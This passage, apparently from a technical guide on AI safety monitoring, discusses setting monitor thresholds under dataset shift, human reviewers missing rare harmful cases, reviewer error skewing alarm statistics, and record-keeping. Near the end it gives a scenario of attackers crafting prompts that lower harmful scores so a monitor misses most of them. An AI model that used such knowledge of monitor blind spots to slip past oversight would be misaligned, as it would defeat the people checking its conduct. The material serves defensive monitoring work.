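González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, tested six methods of estimating how common a class is. Many methods that handled base-rate shift well did not handle other shifts, and none handled every kind they simulated. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, point out that when new data include a kind of case that was absent from the old data, the data alone can't determine the class proportions, so any estimate depends on extra assumptions. Operators face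 the same problem when new types of attack appear.

### How well correction and monitoring have worked

Two sets of experiments from 2026 suggest that new labels help more than corrections made without them. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gates that let a model's answer through only if a score suggests it is right. A gate's precision is the share of the answers it lets through that are correct, and its coverage is the share of all requests that get an answer. The target precision was 0.90. In one test, the models sorted requests by what the user wanted, and the researchers varied how many requests fell outside the categories the models knew.

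| Situation | Response | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests outside the known categories | Keep the old threshold | 0.753 | not given |
| | Reweight using the true proportions | 0.935 | 0.455 |
| | Reweight using estimated proportions | 0.867 | 0.687 |
| 5% of confident correct answers become wrong | Set a new threshold with new labels | 0.913 | 0.517 |

Reweighting restored precision when only the proportions had changed, but the gate then answered fewer than half of all requests. With estimated proportions, the gate answered more requests but missed the precision target. When confident answers became wrong but the requests looked the same, reweighting had no change in the requests to correct for. New labels restored precision, but the gate answered only about half as many requests as before. When 10% of confident correct answers became wrong, no threshold could meet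 the target with enough certainty, so the gate answered no requests.

Priye and colleagues also tested an automatic monitor that labelled 5% of traffic and looked for changes at 40 checkpoints. When 2.5% of confident correct answers became wrong, it detected only 11.3% of these shifts within 2,000 probes. Operators should therefore expect small changes to do some damage before anyone notices, and choose a threshold with some margin.

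Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested EM on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for options the user defines. They resampled five public datasets so that only the class frequencies changed. EM significantly reduced the average gap between Jev's confidence and its accuracy on two datasets, by 2.7 and 1.8 percentage points, and had no significant effect on the other three. On a set of posts labelled for hate speech, EM reduced the gap from 27.1 to 25.4 points. Recalibrating on labelled examples before applying EM reduced it to 7.1 points.

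EM's results depended heavily on the starting base rate. Jev has no training data for these tasks, so Iqbal and colleagues started EM from the average of Jev's own predictions. On the two datasets where EM had helped, starting from the true class frequencies instead made calibration worse than no correction, both for Jev and for the other models without task-specific training. EM needs a starting base rate that matches the model's own probabilities, including their bias. A language model used as a monitor without special training would have the same problem. These tests also favored EM because only class frequencies changed, which may not be true of real traffic.

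### Reviewers who rarely see a harmful case

All of these checks rely on people judging cases correctly, which is hard when harmful cases are rare. Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets, up from 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are also prone to this low-prevalence effect.

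People who rarely find a target become more reluctant to report one and give up the search sooner, as *How one block of trials influences the next* explains. They also usually raise fewer false alarms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared 60 people's searches for common and rare targets and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention.

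For a reviewer, the relevant prevalence is the share of alarms that are for harmful cases. At a threshold of 3.09, that share is 44% among the coding agents, so reviewers there will probably stay alert. In consumer chat it is 0.8%, slightly below the prevalence in Wolfe's rarest condition. If chat reviewers missed 30% of the harmful cases they saw, as Wolfe's participants did, the monitor and reviewers together would catch 56% of harmful chats instead of 80%. The 30% is only a rough guide, because reading a transcript is different from searching an image. Still, an automatic second check that raises the harmful share of what reviewers see from 0.8% to 14% may make them more accurate as well as saving them time.

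Alarm fatigue is a related problem, in which people respond less carefully after many alarms. Evidence from AI systems is limited. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, people refused dangerous commands much less often late in a session than early on. Fatigue could explain this, but the testers had also learned that almost every request was harmless, so the experiment can't separate tiredness from the low-prevalence effect. The distinction matters because shorter shifts would help tired reviewers, while reviewers who have stopped expecting harm need to see more harmful requests.

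Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and working in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, got a similar benefit by scattering 50 known targets with feedback among 250 ordinary searches, 10% of which had a target. People found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. But the benefit depended on how often the known targets matched the real ones, so inserting only one type of attack would probably do little to improve detection of other types.

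Airports in many countries already insert test cases by projecting images of guns and explosives into X-rays of passengers' bags. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not improve sensitivity compared with screening each scan twice.

### How reviewers' mistakes distort the numbers

Reviewers' mistakes also bias the measured predictive value. If they recognize some share of the harmful cases among the alarms and wrongly confirm some share of the benign ones, then

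share of alarms confirmed = true predictive value × share recognized + (1 − true predictive value) × share wrongly confirmed

Suppose reviewers recognize 80% of harmful cases and wrongly confirm 2% of benign ones.

| Threshold 3.09 | Coding agents | Consumer chat |
|---|---|---|
| True predictive value | 44% | 0.8% |
| Share of alarms that reviewers confirm | 37% | 2.6% |
| Confirmed alarms that are really for harmful cases | 97% | 24% |

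The same reviewers make the monitor look worse than it is among the coding agents and three times better than it is in consumer chat. An engineer who believed the chat figure might conclude that harmful chats were about three times as common as they really are, and lower the threshold by about 0.3.

Operators can insert known harmful cases to measure what share reviewers recognize. These cases test only the reviewers if inserted after the monitor, but the whole system if inserted before it. Someone has to remove them from the alarm counts afterwards. Adding 50 known cases to the 1,008 alarms from a million chats would raise the harmful share from 0.8% to 5.5%, and the higher share may also keep reviewers more alert.

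Wrong confirmations are harder to measure this way. If reviewers confirm none of 300 known benign alarms, the true rate of wrong confirmations could still be as high as 1%, which is above the predictive value in consumer chat. Having a second person read every confirmed alarm is easier, since in this example there would be only 26 per 1,000 alarms.

Experts sometimes disagree. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* compared seven experts who looked for prolonged seizures in recordings of brain activity. Individual experts' sensitivity, measured against the majority's view, ranged from 12.5% to 100%. When the researchers left out one expert at a time, the AI system's measured sensitivity varied from 75% to 100%, although its output never changed. The study had at most eight seizure cases, so one disputed label made a large difference.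 Reviews of AI alarms also often find only a few harmful cases, so an operator should keep each reviewer's original verdict as well as the agreed one.

### When to change the threshold and when to replace the monitor

A new threshold is worthwhile when the consequences of errors have changed, when the base rate has moved by more than about a factor of two, or when a labelled sample confirms that scores have shifted. Ignoring smaller changes in the base rate does little harm. Frequent small adjustments would mostly follow chance variation, and each one makes alarm counts harder to compare with those from earlier months. If an operator expects brief waves of attacks, it makes sense to validate a lower threshold in advance, because a wave may be over before reviewers have read enough cases to choose one.

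A new threshold can't make up for a monitor that no longer separates harmful cases from benign ones. Suppose attackers learn to write prompts that lower the centre of the harmful scores from 3.93 to 2. For the coding agents, with a miss as bad as 100 false alarms, the results per million runs would be:

| | Threshold | Share of harmful runs caught | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
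| Before the attackers adapted | 2.55 | 92% | 13,800 |
| After, with the old threshold | 2.55 | 29% | 76,300 |
| After, with the best new threshold | 2.15 | 44% | 71,700 |

Resetting the threshold recovers less than a tenth of the loss, so the operator needs a better monitor or an additional one that examines different evidence. The engineer can compare candidates on the same saved transcripts, including the newest attacks, then run the best one silently beside the old monitor before switching. The new monitor needs its own threshold, even if it scores on the same scale as the old one.

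These decisions depend on records that someone can still interpret a year later. For systems that look for rare laboratory errors, *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* recommends reporting the predictive value, false alerts, missed cases, alerts per number of specimens and the resulting workload for staff. An AI operator also has to record versions and definitions, because a change in either can make two months' figures impossible to compare. A monthly entry for the coding agents might look like this:

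| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Population and unit | Internal coding agents, counted per run |
| Versions | Monitor, prompt, rule for combining scores, and the agents' model |
| Definition of harm | Written definition with examples, and the date of the last change |
| Threshold and reason | 3.09, for a false positive rate of at most 0.1% |
| Alarms | 1,830 in a million runs; 1,800 expected |
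| Alarms read | 100 at random, of which 43 were for harmful runs |
| Runs read below the threshold | 1,000 with scores from 2.33 to 3.09, of which 16 were harmful; 1,000 with lower scores, none harmful |
| Test of reviewers | Recognized 41 of 50 known harmful runs |
| Reasons to recheck early | A new model version, a new kind of work, or alarms outside the expected range two weeks in a row |
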